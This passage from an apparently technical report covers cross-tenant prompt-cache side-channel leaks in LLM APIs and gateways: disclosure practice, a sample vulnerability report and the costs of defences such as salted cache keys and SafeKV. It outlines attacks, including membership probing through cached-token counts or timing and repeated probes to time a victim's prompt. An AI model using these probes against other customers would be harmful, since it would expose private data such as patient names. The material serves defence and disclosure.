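The share of recipients who acted is an unfair measure of how responsible each group was, because Gu and colleagues wrote only to companies whose caching they had detected, and seven of the eight could fix their problem by restricting an existing cache. It is also hard to judge any one company's habits from so few cases. OpenAI acted on two of these reports, but it has far more security staff than a small host.

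Whether the software is hosted or open source matters more. A hosted provider can protect every customer at once without asking them to upgrade. But outsiders can't see its code, so customers may never learn that a flaw existed or whether it was fixed. In the 2024 case, most of what the public knows comes from the researchers. An open-source project publishes its advisories, versions and patches, but its maintainers can't update operators' servers. Each operator has to notice the advisory, upgrade and, for vLLM's timing leak, set the salt correctly.

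Naming a company publicly does not seem to have been decisive. The changes that Gu and colleagues report came after private notices, with publication a possibility. OpenRouter was named in May 2026 and still leaked that summer. A gateway may need more than two months to rebuild its routing, but it can publish a warning in that time.

*Whisper Leak* also names the four providers that fixed the problem but not those that refused. This rewards cooperation and avoids pointing attackers to unprotected services, but it also prevents customers from identifying the providers that refused. Gu and colleagues named all seven providers where they had found global sharing, but only one that had fixed it. To work out whether an old prompt was exposed, a customer needs to know whether the provider had the flaw, whether it fixed it, and when.

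## What should a good report of such a flaw contain, and who should receive it?

A good report shows that text from one account produced a cache hit in another, gives the provider everything it needs to repeat the test, and states when the researcher plans to publish. It should go first to the company that can separate the two accounts' caches. That is the provider if the leak appears with direct API access, and the gateway if the leak appears only when requests go through the gateway. Most disclosure norms developed around software that customers install and patch themselves, so they only partly fit cache leaks.

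### The general standards

The main international standard for vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147 from ISO (2018), is still current after a review in 2024. It covers services as well as products, so it applies to hosted APIs. But ISO wrote it for vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure", and it gives researchers no right to an answer. A companion report from ISO (2022), ISO/IEC TR 5895, covers flaws that involve several vendors, including "dependent" ones. Deployers and gateways are in roughly that position, because their products rely on a provider's service.

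Researchers usually consult guidance on disclosure deadlines from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports between researchers and vendors. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default of 45 days from the first report to publication, whether or not a fix exists. It allows exceptions for active exploitation, unusually serious or trivial threats, and problems that require a change to an established standard. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range and 24 to 48 hours as a common time for acknowledging a report. CERT/CC recommends treating the publication date as a starting point for negotiation.

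### Do bug bounties cover cache leaks?

Many companies take reports through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 40% ran a bounty and 36% had no reporting channel. Only 48 vendors' policies mentioned AI flaws. Nine of those listed access to data as in scope, and none excluded it.

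That count has no separate category for side channels, so the status of a timing leak is less certain. A researcher should therefore describe the flaw as access to another customer's data, with timing or token counts as the method.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty policies are similarly unclear about cache sharing. Anthropic's policy of May 2026 covers flaws in infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model output. Its exclusions don't mention side channels or leaks between customers. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* directs reports about access to data beyond a user's permissions to the company's separate security bounty. A cache hit between organisations should qualify at both companies, since both promise to keep organisations apart, but the wording doesn't guarantee it.

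Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws. Vendors could raise any of these objections to a cache report, but a careful researcher can answer most of them in advance.

| Reason for exclusion | Vendors | What the report can include |
|---|---|---|
| no demonstrated impact | 8 | a hit on another account's text, and a realistic template that would expose a name or number |
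| expected behaviour | 7 | the provider's own promise of isolation, with the date |
| not reproducible | 5 | the results of every run, including misses |
| low risk | 4 | separate severity ratings for different kinds of deployment |

The second objection is the hardest to answer when the provider has documented the sharing. The researcher can still argue that customers wouldn't expect it, but the provider will probably respond with a clearer warning. Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to document a security risk. It offers the same amount when it helps coordinate a fix by a third party, so a researcher who finds a leak at a gateway has little financial reason to report it to Anthropic.

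### Is good-faith testing protected?

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws but in only 18% of the others. They also cite calls for legal protection, standard report formats and relays that would pass reports along the supply chain. Such a relay would help with a gateway leak, where a researcher now has to work out which companies handled a request.

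Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a safe harbour. In a July 2024 version of its bounty page, OpenAI requires researchers to use only their own accounts. Anthropic forbids attacking other people's accounts or using tools that generate a lot of traffic. The test with two accounts and four requests is well within these limits. A timing audit with thousands of requests is harder to defend, and a researcher should ask permission before running one.

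The protection has two gaps. It binds only the company that offers it, so a researcher who tests Claude through a gateway also needs the gateway's permission. Each company also decides for itself whether the researcher followed the rules.

Anthropic asks researchers not to tell the public or any third party about a flaw until it gives written permission, and it sets no time limit. Read strictly, this would stop a researcher from asking CERT/CC for help when Anthropic doesn't reply. It doesn't stop anyone from reporting a similar flaw to another company, and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks for separate reports to each affected AI service. OpenAI's 2024 rules also require confidentiality, but the company aims to authorise publication within 90 days. A researcher who plans to publish on a fixed date should get the company's agreement early or accept that they may lose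 the reward and the safe harbour by publishing.

### Can a hosted leak get a CVE ID?

A hosted service can have a CVE ID even if its customers have nothing to install. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, prohibit the organisations that assign IDs from refusing one solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. If all affected products are hosted, the record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service".

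Companies use this freedom differently. SecurityWeek reports that Google Cloud assigns IDs to critical flaws even when customers don't have to do anything. OpenAI (2025) says in its CVE policy that it will generally not reserve IDs for server-side issues, presumably because a CVE record mainly helps people find and update vulnerable software. But a record would also give customers a public description of a leak and the dates when it affected them. The CVE Program recommends an ID when a flaw requires other parties to assess their risk, as the clinic would have to after a leak of patients' names.

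OpenAI gets the first opportunity to assign CVE IDs for its own products. If it declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, and the flaw is already public, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds that one does, another organisation assigns the ID. A researcher can therefore get a CVE record without OpenAI's agreement, but probably only after the flaw is public.

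A flaw at many providers may need one vulnerability ID or several. Products that share the vulnerable code get a single ID, so ten hosts running the same faulty engine share one. Products with separate code should get separate IDs, even if their developers independently made the same mistake. A gateway that misuses a provider's API gets its own ID if the API can be used securely, for example by giving every customer a separate credential. If it can't, one ID covers the problem for everyone.

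The CVE Program also advises that an insecure default should count as a vulnerability if it is surprising or poorly documented, but may not if it is well documented and widely known. Cache sharing within an OpenAI organisation probably falls into the second group. A gateway that puts unrelated customers into one organisation without telling them belongs in the first, even if every provider behind it fully documents its own rules.

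### Does EU law require a report?

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They must do so within 24 hours, according to the law firm Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). Reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

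An API sold on its own is probably outside the Act. In July 2026, the European Commission published non-binding guidance on which products the Act covers. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, quotes the guidance as excluding software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" unless there is another reason to include it.

A remote service can still count as part of a product. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists three conditions: the service processes data at a distance, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed it or was responsible for its development. Applied to LLM services, these conditions suggest the following:

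| What a company supplies | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| an API on its own | probably not |
| a mobile app and the same company's API behind it | probably to both |
| a mobile app that relies on another company's API | to the app, but probably not to the API |
| a serving engine sold for customers to install | yes |

Even when the Act applies, a researcher's report doesn't by itself start the 24-hour reporting period. That period starts when the manufacturer learns of active exploitation or a severe incident, and none of the published cache studies documents an attack on a real customer. Other laws may matter more. If someone used a leak to learn that the clinic was treating Maria Lopez, the companies involved would have to consider their duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

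### Naming providers, releasing code and setting deadlines

Naming a provider helps both its customers and attackers. It also gives a slow company a reason to act, but it can be unfair to the companies a researcher happened to test, because their untested competitors may look safer than they are.

Once the leak is fixed, researchers should publish the provider's name and the dates of exposure, because the name is then of almost no use to attackers. If the deadline passes without a fix, the case for naming the provider depends on whether customers can protect themselves. With cache leaks they often can, because a deployer can put a long secret random value at the very start of its prompts, which stops outsiders from matching anything after it.

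People have long disagreed about whether to publish code that exploits a flaw. In 2000, Government Technology reported that CERT would publish flaws after 45 days but continue to withhold exploit code. Code for a two-account test lets providers repeat the test and deployers check their own gateways. It is also easy to misuse, because someone could replace the random text with a guess about a stranger's prompt and check whether that prompt is in the cache. But keeping the code secret would do little to prevent attacks, since the test consists of ordinary API requests that any programmer could write in an afternoon.

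Researchers should, however, withhold code that searches for unknown text token by token, at least until the affected services have fixed the leak. Such code would save an attacker much more work, and a provider doesn't need it to confirm that two accounts share a cache.

A fixed deadline protects the public when a company stays silent, as OpenRouter did after Fahey's report, and lets several providers prepare for the same date. However, a gateway may be unable to separate its customers until its providers supply more caches, and a provider under pressure may turn off caching altogether, which would make every customer's requests slower and more expensive. CERT/CC allows extra time for changes to an established standard, and a leak that several companies must fix together deserves similar flexibility.

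The reporter can set a firm publication date but extend it if the company has already put an interim measure in place. This gives the company time to redesign its cache without leaving its customers exposed meanwhile.

### A model report

Suppose a researcher finds a leak at Corvane, an invented provider that promises every organisation a separate cache. Corvane reports cached-token counts, so the researcher can use the four-request test. The core of the report could look like this:

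| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | Text from one Corvane organisation produces cache hits in another, contrary to Corvane's documentation. |
| Scope | Model Corvane 2, EU region, direct API access, default settings, 5 to 7 January 2027. Other models and regions not tested. |
| Accounts and data | Two organisations, both owned by the researcher. All prompts consist of 2,000 random tokens. |
| Evidence | 20 runs: 14 with hits between the organisations, 4 without, 2 inconclusive. |
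| Negative controls | No hits on unrelated text in the 18 valid runs. No hits in 20 extra runs where the first organisation sent a different text. |
| Limits | No attempt to recover unknown text or to probe real customers. Cause unknown. |
| Interim measure | Restrict cache reuse to one organisation, or turn off caching for this model. |
| Attachments | Test script, request IDs, times and all responses. |
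| Planned publication | 12 April 2027. |

The request IDs and times are particularly useful because Corvane can match them with its own logs to find which cache entry each request used. The report should also include the four misses. They show that the leak is intermittent, which may point to routing, and they keep an engineer who sees one miss from dismissing the report.

Severity depends on what Corvane's customers put in their prompts. Following the reasoning in the vLLM case, the researcher could suggest a CVSS score of 3.1 for a chatbot that takes free text, 4.3 for a bank that uses a known template, and 6.5 for a clinic whose template contains patients' names.

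A single score would hide these differences. If Corvane's form accepts only one, the researcher should enter the highest score that fits a realistic customer and explain what it assumes about that customer.

The researcher sends the report to Corvane's security channel, not to general customer support. A company's security.txt file, a standard page on its website, usually gives the address. Reporting channels change, so the address is worth checking. Anthropic, for example, closed its separate disclosure programme to new reports in May 2026 and now directs researchers to its bug bounty.

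The schedule might run as follows:

- On 12 January, the researcher sends the report and proposes a publication date 90 days later.
- By 15 January, Corvane should have acknowledged it. Anthropic and OpenAI both aim to acknowledge reports within three business days.
- On 26 January, if Corvane still hasn't replied, the researcher asks CERT/CC to coordinate.
- By 26 February, day 45, Corvane should have an interim measure in place.
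- On 12 April, the researcher and Corvane publish, unless they have agreed on another date.

Gateways that resell Corvane's models should hear about the leak before publication. Their customers are exposed even in bring-your-own-key mode, because separate credentials don't help when the provider shares its cache between organisations. Corvane is the natural one to tell them, but if CERT/CC is handling the case and Corvane doesn't respond, CERT/CC can. CERT/CC's process, described in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, includes alerting downstream vendors before the disclosure date.

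If the leak had appeared only through a gateway, the report would go mainly to the gateway. It would include a comparison with direct access to show that Corvane keeps its own customers apart. Corvane should get a separate report asking for a way to isolate the gateway's customers. Without a way to do this, the gateway may correctly reply that it can't fix the problem alone.

Once Corvane announces a fix, the researcher repeats the test in both directions between the accounts, with the same controls. Because the original leak was intermittent, the retest needs many runs. After 60 valid runs without a hit, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate still extends up to about 6%. The researcher should also compare response times, in case Corvane has hidden the token counts but still shares the cache. Corvane should confirm that every cache key now includes the organisation's identity.

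### What deployers need to know, and when

Deployers can't install a patch for a hosted service, but they may have to change their prompts, switch routes or tell their own customers. A useful notice gives them:

- the affected models, regions and gateway routes
- the first and last dates of exposure, or a statement that the provider doesn't know them
- what an outsider could learn, with an example of a risky template
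- whether the provider searched its logs for probing, and how far back those logs go
- what to change now, and whether the change is still necessary after the fix

Timing the notice to customers is difficult because anyone with a payment card can become one. A private notice would reach attackers too, and it would probably become public within hours. If the provider can fix the leak in a few days, it should do so first and notify everyone immediately afterwards. Customers lose little by waiting, since the fix protects them without any work from them.

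A provider that needs longer to fix the flaw should notify deployers earlier. If Corvane expected to need three months and gave no notice until then, the clinic would send patients' names through a leaking cache throughout, without knowing it could protect them by adding a secret value to its prompts. Corvane should tell deployers about that workaround as soon as it has tested it, even though the notice will give attackers a hint. It can withhold the details of the test until publication.

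Deployers also need a notice if the provider decides that the sharing is a documented feature. An email explaining which customers share a cache and how to opt out would let the clinic reconsider a decision it based on the old documentation.

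## What does full isolation cost?

Full isolation prevents requests from reusing cache entries that another tenant created. The extra hashing takes about a microsecond per request. The main expense is recomputing text that several tenants share, and it varies widely. A clinic that sends hundreds of prompts an hour with the same opening loses almost nothing, because it can reuse its own entries. A service with thousands of occasional users who all start from the same long instructions may pay two or three times as much for input.

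### Adding the customer to the cache key

vLLM's cache salt changes the first link of the hash chain. Addagada derives the salt from the customer's identity with HMAC, a standard way of hashing a message together with a secret key. Only someone who holds the key can compute the result:

```
salt = HMAC(secret key, customer ID)
h_0  = H(salt, tokens 0 to B-1)
h_j  = H(h_(j-1), tokens jB to (j+1)B-1)      for j = 1, 2, 3, ...
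```

Adding a salt to block 0 changes every later hash in the chain. A stranger who sends the clinic's exact prompt will therefore never hit the clinic's cache entries. The clinic's own requests all carry the same salt, so they can still reuse one another's blocks. In a radix tree like SGLang's, the equivalent is a separate root for each customer.

Yan and Zhang tested both forms of isolation in SGLang against three published attacks. Without a defence, the most successful attack recovered 92.4% of its targets. With a separate tree for each tenant, no attack recovered more than 1%, and with salts none recovered anything.

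Computing a salted key adds little time to a request. In 10,000 trials on a laptop, Addagada measured a median of 0.3 microseconds for an ordinary hash and 1.6 microseconds for a salted key. The difference is about 0.004% of the 32.8 milliseconds that a fully cached request took in the A100 test. The engine derives the salt once per request, however long the prompt is.

### Why the server should choose the salt

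The cache salt is a field in the request, so an operator can let customers fill it in themselves, as Weights & Biases does. A customer who picks a long random value and keeps it secret is protected. But some customers will leave the field empty, and others may use something guessable, such as a company name. Anyone who guesses the value can hit that customer's cache entries.

Sun and colleagues compared customer-chosen and server-chosen labels on the five gateways they had running. They replaced the provider with a local program that imitated its cache, and two customers of each gateway shared one credential. When the customers chose different labels, four gateways kept their cache entries separate. LiteLLM didn't, because it dropped the label. When one customer copied the other's label, they shared cache entries on all five gateways.

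As in their test with OpenAI, copying stopped working once the gateway, here NewAPI, replaced customers' labels with its own. It derived each label from the customer's login, so customers could still reuse their own entries. In outline, NewAPI computes:

```
label = first 128 bits of HMAC(secret key, "tenant/v1", customer,
                               model, provider, policy version)
```

The gateway records the length of each field before hashing. Otherwise, customer 12 with model 3 would produce the same string as customer 1 with model 23. The policy version lets an operator change the scheme without mixing old and new entries. If the gateway can't construct a valid label, it has to refuse the request, because sending it with an empty label would put the prompt in a shared cache.

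Accidental label collisions are too unlikely to matter in practice. If N customers each have w versions of their label in use, the probability that any two labels match is at most (wN)² / 2^129. For ten million customers with two versions each, that bound is about 6 × 10^-25.

If the server always overwrites the value the client sends, even a plain customer number would keep entries apart. The keyed hash helps when some route doesn't overwrite it, because an attacker who knows the clinic's customer number still can't work out its label. The hash also keeps customers' identities out of the requests that a gateway forwards.

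### What separate credentials cost in reliability

If a provider doesn't guarantee that it separates caches by label, a gateway can give each customer a separate provider credential, as long as the provider supplies enough separate caches. This makes the service less resilient, because the gateway can no longer retry a failed request with another customer's credential.

Sun and colleagues tested this by making one customer's credential return errors while the other customer's kept working. On all five gateways, the affected customer's requests failed instead of moving to the working credential. This is safe, but a gateway with pooled credentials could have answered those requests. The researchers also ran their isolation policy on 50,000 simulated request histories that included failures, retries and interrupted answers. The policy refused 8,389 of them, about one in six. The researchers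 added the failures deliberately, so this is not a forecast of real outages.

Isolation can also make customers reach a rate limit sooner. Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache towards its limit on input tokens. Suppose the limit is one million tokens a minute and each prompt has 5,000 reusable tokens and 500 new ones. With cache hits, a customer can send 2,000 requests a minute. Without them, each request counts as 5,500 tokens, so the customer can send only 181.

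### Estimating the lost reuse

The extra prefill depends on how many cache hits rely on other tenants' entries:

```
extra tokens per request = h x c x L

h = share of requests that hit the cache when everyone shares it
c = share of those hits that only another tenant's entry can supply
L = tokens reused per hit
```

Suppose prompts average 3,000 tokens, 80% of them hit a shared cache, and each hit reuses 2,500 tokens. The server then has to process 3,000 - 0.8 x 2,500 = 1,000 tokens per request. Isolation changes this as follows:

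| Hits that rely on other tenants | Extra tokens per request | Tokens to process | Increase in prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | none |
| 10% | 200 | 1,200 | 20% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100% |
| 100% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 200% |

The server also has to generate answers, and isolation doesn't make that part any slower, so its total work rises by less than these percentages. Yan and Zhang give the effect on capacity, meaning the number of requests the same hardware can handle:

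```
capacity with sharing          extra prefill work per request
------------------------ = 1 + -----------------------------------
capacity with isolation        total work per request with sharing
```

If prefill makes up 40% of the server's work and isolation doubles the prefill work, total work rises by 40%. The same hardware can then handle about 71% as many requests (1/1.4).

### What researchers measured

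Yan and Zhang sent public instruction prompts from 500 simulated users to three models. On a 14-billion-parameter model, isolation raised the median TTFT by 44% to 46%. Separate trees and per-request salts gave almost the same result, which suggests that users in this workload rarely repeated their own prompts. If they had done so often, separate trees would have preserved that reuse and given a lower TTFT than salts.

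The 45% figure also reflects an unusual server. Yan and Zhang let it handle only one request at a time, because this makes cache timing easier to observe. Real servers process many requests together. When the researchers allowed 16 at once, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 tenants whose prompts began with the same text, the cost depended on how busy the server was:

| Requests per second | Median TTFT, shared cache | Median TTFT, separate trees |
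|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86 ms | 88 ms |
| 16 | 542 ms | 1,858 ms |

At 8 requests per second, the graphics processor had spare capacity, so the recomputation had little effect. At 16, it was close to its limit, so the extra work created a queue and the wait more than tripled. In a related test, the isolated server completed at most about 14 requests per second. When requests arrived at 24 per second, a server that kept the shared cache completed about 1.6 times as many as the isolated one. For that workload, a provider would need roughly 60% more hardware to isolate its tenants and serve the same traffic.

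*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) varied whose prompts users repeated. It ran five workloads built from real chat prompts on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with ten users who sent 100 requests apiece. Isolation performed about as well as a fully shared cache when users repeated only their own prompts, but it produced no cache hits when they repeated only one another's.

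In tests by Pennas and colleagues, a selective defence they had designed took up to 30% less time to answer than full isolation, which means isolation took up to 43% longer. This is close to Yan and Zhang's figure, although the two teams used different serving engines and hardware. However, both teams were comparing isolation with a defence of their own, so they had good reason to include workloads where isolation does badly.

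Isolation also uses more memory, which the formula for extra prefill leaves out. On the 40-gigabyte A100 that Pennas and colleagues used, the 13-billion-parameter model left 15.7 gigabytes for the cache, enough for some 19,000 tokens at about 0.8 megabytes each. One shared copy of a 2,000-token instruction would take about a tenth of that space, but ten separate copies would not fit, so the engine would have to evict entries that tenants could otherwise have reused. Many newer models need much less memory per token, but isolation still multiplies the number of copies.

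Sun and colleagues estimated the cost in money using 5,713 requests from 3,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They placed each request after a public opening from a coding tool or similar agent. The five openings ranged from 1,553 to 8,523 tokens. They assumed that reading a token from the cache costs 0.1 times the normal input price and writing one costs 1.25 times. Under these assumptions, full isolation cost between 2.29 and 3.14 times as much as sharing everything.

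These figures are calculated token charges, so they don't measure effects on speed or hardware. They also depend on the prompts' long shared openings. Isolation would add less to these charges if the instructions were short or users wrote their entire prompts, because the prompts would have far less text in common.

### When per-user caching keeps most of the benefit

Gu and colleagues advocate per-user caching, which is affordable if customers send enough requests to benefit from their own entries. Under isolation, each customer pays once to store a common prompt opening and can then reuse it until the entry expires.

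This example uses the same price assumptions as the WildChat calculation, and one unit is the price of one normal input token. Every prompt has a 5,000-token public opening and 500 new tokens, which the service also writes to the cache. With a fully shared cache, reading the opening costs 500 units and writing the new text costs 625, so each request costs about 1,125 units.

| Requests per customer before the entry expires | Average cost per request | Compared with sharing |
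|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,875 | 6.1 times |
| 2 | 4,000 | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 1,700 | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 1,183 | 1.05 times |

This explains much of the disagreement about what isolation costs. The WildChat sample averages only 1.9 requests per conversation. If each conversation belongs to a different customer, more than half of all requests are a customer's first and have to store the opening again. The clinic, which sends hundreds of requests an hour, is at the other end of the table.

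Per-user caching also works well for long conversations. Each new turn repeats all the earlier ones, so the provider can reuse what it cached for the same customer moments before. Addagada considers this the largest source of cache reuse, and isolation preserves all of it. Hits between customers come mainly from shared system prompts. Pennas and colleagues cite an earlier study of real chat data in which between 9% and 60% of requests shared a prefix with the same user's earlier requests, while up to 30% shared one with another user's. These ranges are wide, so a provider has to measure its own traffic.

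Per-user caching should therefore keep most of the benefit for chatbots with long conversations, programmers who work in the same files all day and companies that steadily send similar prompts. It will keep little for a service where thousands of people each ask one question and every prompt starts with the same long instructions.

Isolation tends to slow responses most where the leak is easiest to observe, because a larger time gap between cache hits and misses means that each hit saves more time and is easier for an attacker to recognise. The gap grows with the length of the shared prefix, as the A100 test showed, and with the size of the model, as Pennas and colleagues found.

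Heavy load breaks this link. As requests per second rose, queueing delays hid the gap until hits and misses looked almost the same. Yet lost reuse adds the most delay on a busy server, as the jump to 1,858 milliseconds shows. Sharing the cache only at busy times, when timing reveals least, would not help if the provider's API also reports cached-token counts, which load doesn't affect.

### Sharing only the public opening

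Much of the cost of isolation comes from recomputing text that is no secret, such as the published instructions of a coding tool. A public-private split lets everyone share the cached opening and adds the customer's salt where the private text begins. If block k is the first private block, the chain becomes:

```
before block k:   h_j = H(h_(j-1), tokens of block j)          shared
block k:          h_k = H(salt, h_(k-1), tokens of block k)    one customer
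after block k:    h_j = H(h_(j-1), tokens of block j)          one customer
```

The last line contains no salt, but the chaining keeps its blocks private too.

Addagada estimated the benefit for the 2,119-token prompt from the A100 test, assuming that the first 2,000 tokens are public. With 16-token blocks, the engine can reuse 125 of the 133 blocks and has to compute only eight. The published estimate matches this calculation:

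```
time with split    = 32.8 + 149.6 x 119/2,119          = 41.2 ms
benefit retained   = (149.6 - 41.2) / (149.6 - 32.8)   = 92.8%
```

With a 1,500-token public opening and 619 private tokens, the same method gives 62.6%. Nobody has measured either figure on a running system. Both are probably a little low, because the calculation counts some fixed overhead twice. Linear interpolation between the cached and uncached times would give 94.4% and 70.8%.

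The comparison also overstates how much time the split usually adds. The 32.8 milliseconds are for a request whose private part is also already in the cache. If two customers have different private text, the server has to compute each customer's part even in a fully shared cache, so the split adds no time. It adds time only when customers happen to send the same private text, or when part of the public opening ends up on the private side.

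The WildChat calculation supports this. Sharing only the public opening raised the modelled cost by just 1.7% to 2.5% compared with sharing everything, and customers never reused one another's private tokens. Almost all the added cost of full isolation in that workload therefore came from not sharing public text.

The split between public and private tokens has to fall on a block boundary. Sun and colleagues modelled a cache that reports reuse in blocks of 128 tokens. A public opening of 2,000 tokens would end inside the block that covers tokens 1,921 to 2,048. If the engine treats that whole block as public, it also shares the first 48 private tokens. The safe choice is to end the public part at token 1,920 and compute the last 80 public tokens separately for each customer. With 16-token blocks, the opening ends at a boundary, so all 2,000 tokens can be shared.

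Somebody also has to decide what is public. Sun and colleagues recommend that the operator register fixed templates and treat everything else as private, including instructions written for one user, retrieved documents, tool results, stored memories and details of the user's computer. Values that the software inserts into a public template are also private. The operator then doesn't have to rely on a program to recognise secrets, but must register a new version whenever a template changes.

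A long opening that many people use can still be confidential. Addagada argues that salting a shared opening protects nothing, because everyone's requests match it and a hit doesn't distinguish one customer from another. This is true of published instructions, although a hit still reveals that someone has used them recently. But Addagada also points out that a company's instructions may contain confidential rules. If those are in the shared part, an outsider can test a guess about them. A confidential opening should have its own salt, shared only among the company's users.

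In mid-2026, serving engines did not yet support this kind of split directly. vLLM's cache salt applies from the first block, so an engine would need another setting to specify where the private part begins.

A gateway or deployer that can't change the engine can put a secret marker for each customer into the prompt, just after the public opening, so that nobody else can get a cache hit on the text that follows.

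However, the marker can interfere with the model's performance. Sun and colleagues found that a marker of 96 to 128 bits took up a median of 17 to 24 tokens. In their local test, two marker designs reduced the score on one set of tasks from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85. A small trial of 48 requests to a closed-weight model found no decline caused by the marker alone. Anyone who uses this method should first check that it doesn't make the model worse at their own tasks.

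### Flushing and short lifetimes

A provider can also keep the shared cache but empty it often. Addagada simulated a cache that the server cleared at the end of each session. In 1,000 trials, an attack modelled on PromptPeek still succeeded 19.5% of the time and one modelled on InputSnatch 9.8%, because the attacker could probe while the session was still active. The exact percentages depend on the simulation's settings. Addagada also simulated a salt, which stopped every attack, but this result was true by construction.

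A short cache lifetime does not stop a membership test, and an attacker can use it to learn more precisely when the victim sent a prompt. Suppose entries last five minutes and each use resets the timer. An attacker who wants to know when the clinic asks about Maria Lopez can send the matching prompt every five minutes and a few seconds. If nobody else has used the entry since the attacker's last prompt, it has expired and the attacker sees a miss. A hit means that someone else used it during the last five minutes.

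Covering an eight-hour working day takes at most 96 such probes. If cache entries last 24 hours, one probe at the end of the day might be enough, but it would show only that someone had sent the prompt at some point that day.

Short cache lifetimes work better against reconstruction, which takes many more requests. At ten requests per second, an attacker can send 3,000 in five minutes, far fewer than the 136,034 that Sun and colleagues calculated for a wallet recovery phrase. The protection is weaker when each use resets the timer, because correct guesses can keep part of the victim's entry in the cache.

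With frequent flushing, customers also lose some of their own cache hits. Someone who sends a request every ten minutes gets steady hits when entries last half an hour and none when they last five minutes. Salting preserves this reuse and still prevents hits between customers. For a cache that finds entries by hash, frequent flushing is a poor substitute for a salt, but it can be a stopgap while an operator adds one. Flushing can also limit what people who share a salt within one organisation learn about each other.

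### Turning caching off

Turning off prefix caching removes the whole leak it causes, including between users who share an account. It also gives up more of caching's savings than any other remedy, because customers can no longer reuse even their own cached text.

Conversations suffer most. Suppose each of 20 turns adds 500 tokens. With caching, the server processes each token once, or 10,000 in total. Without caching between requests, it has to process the whole conversation again at every turn:

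```
500 x (1 + 2 + ... + 20) = 105,000 tokens
```

That is more than ten times the prefill. A salt would have added almost no prefill for this customer, since nearly all the reuse is within one conversation. The A100 test suggests users would wait about four and a half times as long for the answer to a single request to begin under full isolation.

Turning caching off makes most sense as an emergency measure, or for the few prompts where even a small leak would be serious. A provider that discovers a leak can turn caching off immediately, without redesigning its cache keys or working out which customers belong together. Doing so has almost no downside for prompts that nobody repeats, because their cached data would not have been reused.

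A deployer may also be able to turn caching off for only part of a prompt. On the Claude API, for example, the clinic could place its cache breakpoint between its general instructions and the patient's name. Its requests would still reuse the cached instructions, but the name would never enter the prompt cache.

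## Can a shared cache be made safe without full isolation?

A provider can keep much of the speed of a shared cache and still stop most of the published attacks, but every design that researchers have tested lets some probes through. Often the first correct guess succeeds. That is enough for a membership test but hardly helps with reconstruction, which takes many guesses.

Some designs stop customers from reusing particular cache entries, so a probe for one of those entries gets neither a faster response nor a higher cached-token count. Other designs allow the reuse but hide its effects, so they have to hide both the faster response and the higher count.

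### SafeKV: letting software decide what is private

With a public-private split, an operator has to register the text that customers may share. SafeKV, which Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, built on top of SGLang, leaves that decision to software:

1. SafeKV marks every new cache entry as private and records who created it. Only that customer can reuse it.
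2. A detector searches the text for private information in the background.
3. If the detector finds none, the entry becomes available to everyone.
4. A monitor watches who uses the entry and can make it private again.

The detector first checks for fixed patterns such as phone numbers, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, then checks for less regular cases, such as an email address spelled out as "Kevin, dot, James, at Gmail, dot com". This takes 113 to 125 milliseconds. If the small model's result is uncertain, SafeKV uses the provider's main model, which also receives the recent conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests reach this step. Slow detection delays sharing but doesn't have to delay the customer's answer.

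Pattern matching alone was 37% to 39% accurate. The small model reached about 97% on ordinary examples, but roughly 50% on longer prompts where the context made something private. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, was more than 90% accurate on those longer prompts. Specialised detectors also performed poorly on unfamiliar material. One with a reported accuracy of 99.4% found only 33.4% of the private details when the test covered 16 new categories.

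Chu and colleagues calculate the risk of a leak by multiplying the stages' miss rates:

```
chance that a secret becomes shared = m1 x m2 x m3

m1 = share of secrets that the patterns miss
m2 = share of those that the small model misses
m3 = share of those that the main model misses
```

With miss rates of 60%, 5% and 10%, for example, 0.3% of secrets would become shared. But the main model checks only the cases where the small model had low confidence. If the small model made all its mistakes with high confidence, the main model would correct none of them, and 3% of secrets would become shared.

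The performance tests ran on a server with eight NVIDIA H20 processors. In long conversations with DeepSeek-R1, full isolation raised the TTFT by 118% compared with a fully shared cache, while SafeKV raised it by 34%. At 16 requests per second, SafeKV handled 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as full isolation, depending on the model and workload. SafeKV made little difference for short single questions, because there was little to reuse. When all prompts began with the same 8,192-token system prompt, sharing only that prompt and isolating the rest was slightly faster than SafeKV. A provider that already knows which text is public may therefore not need a detector.

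In more than 94% of cases on average, attackers in the security tests could not reliably tell cache hits from misses. The monitor is supposed to limit the damage in the remaining cases. For each cache entry, it divides the number of distinct customers by the number of hits, so 100 hits from two customers give a ratio of 0.02.

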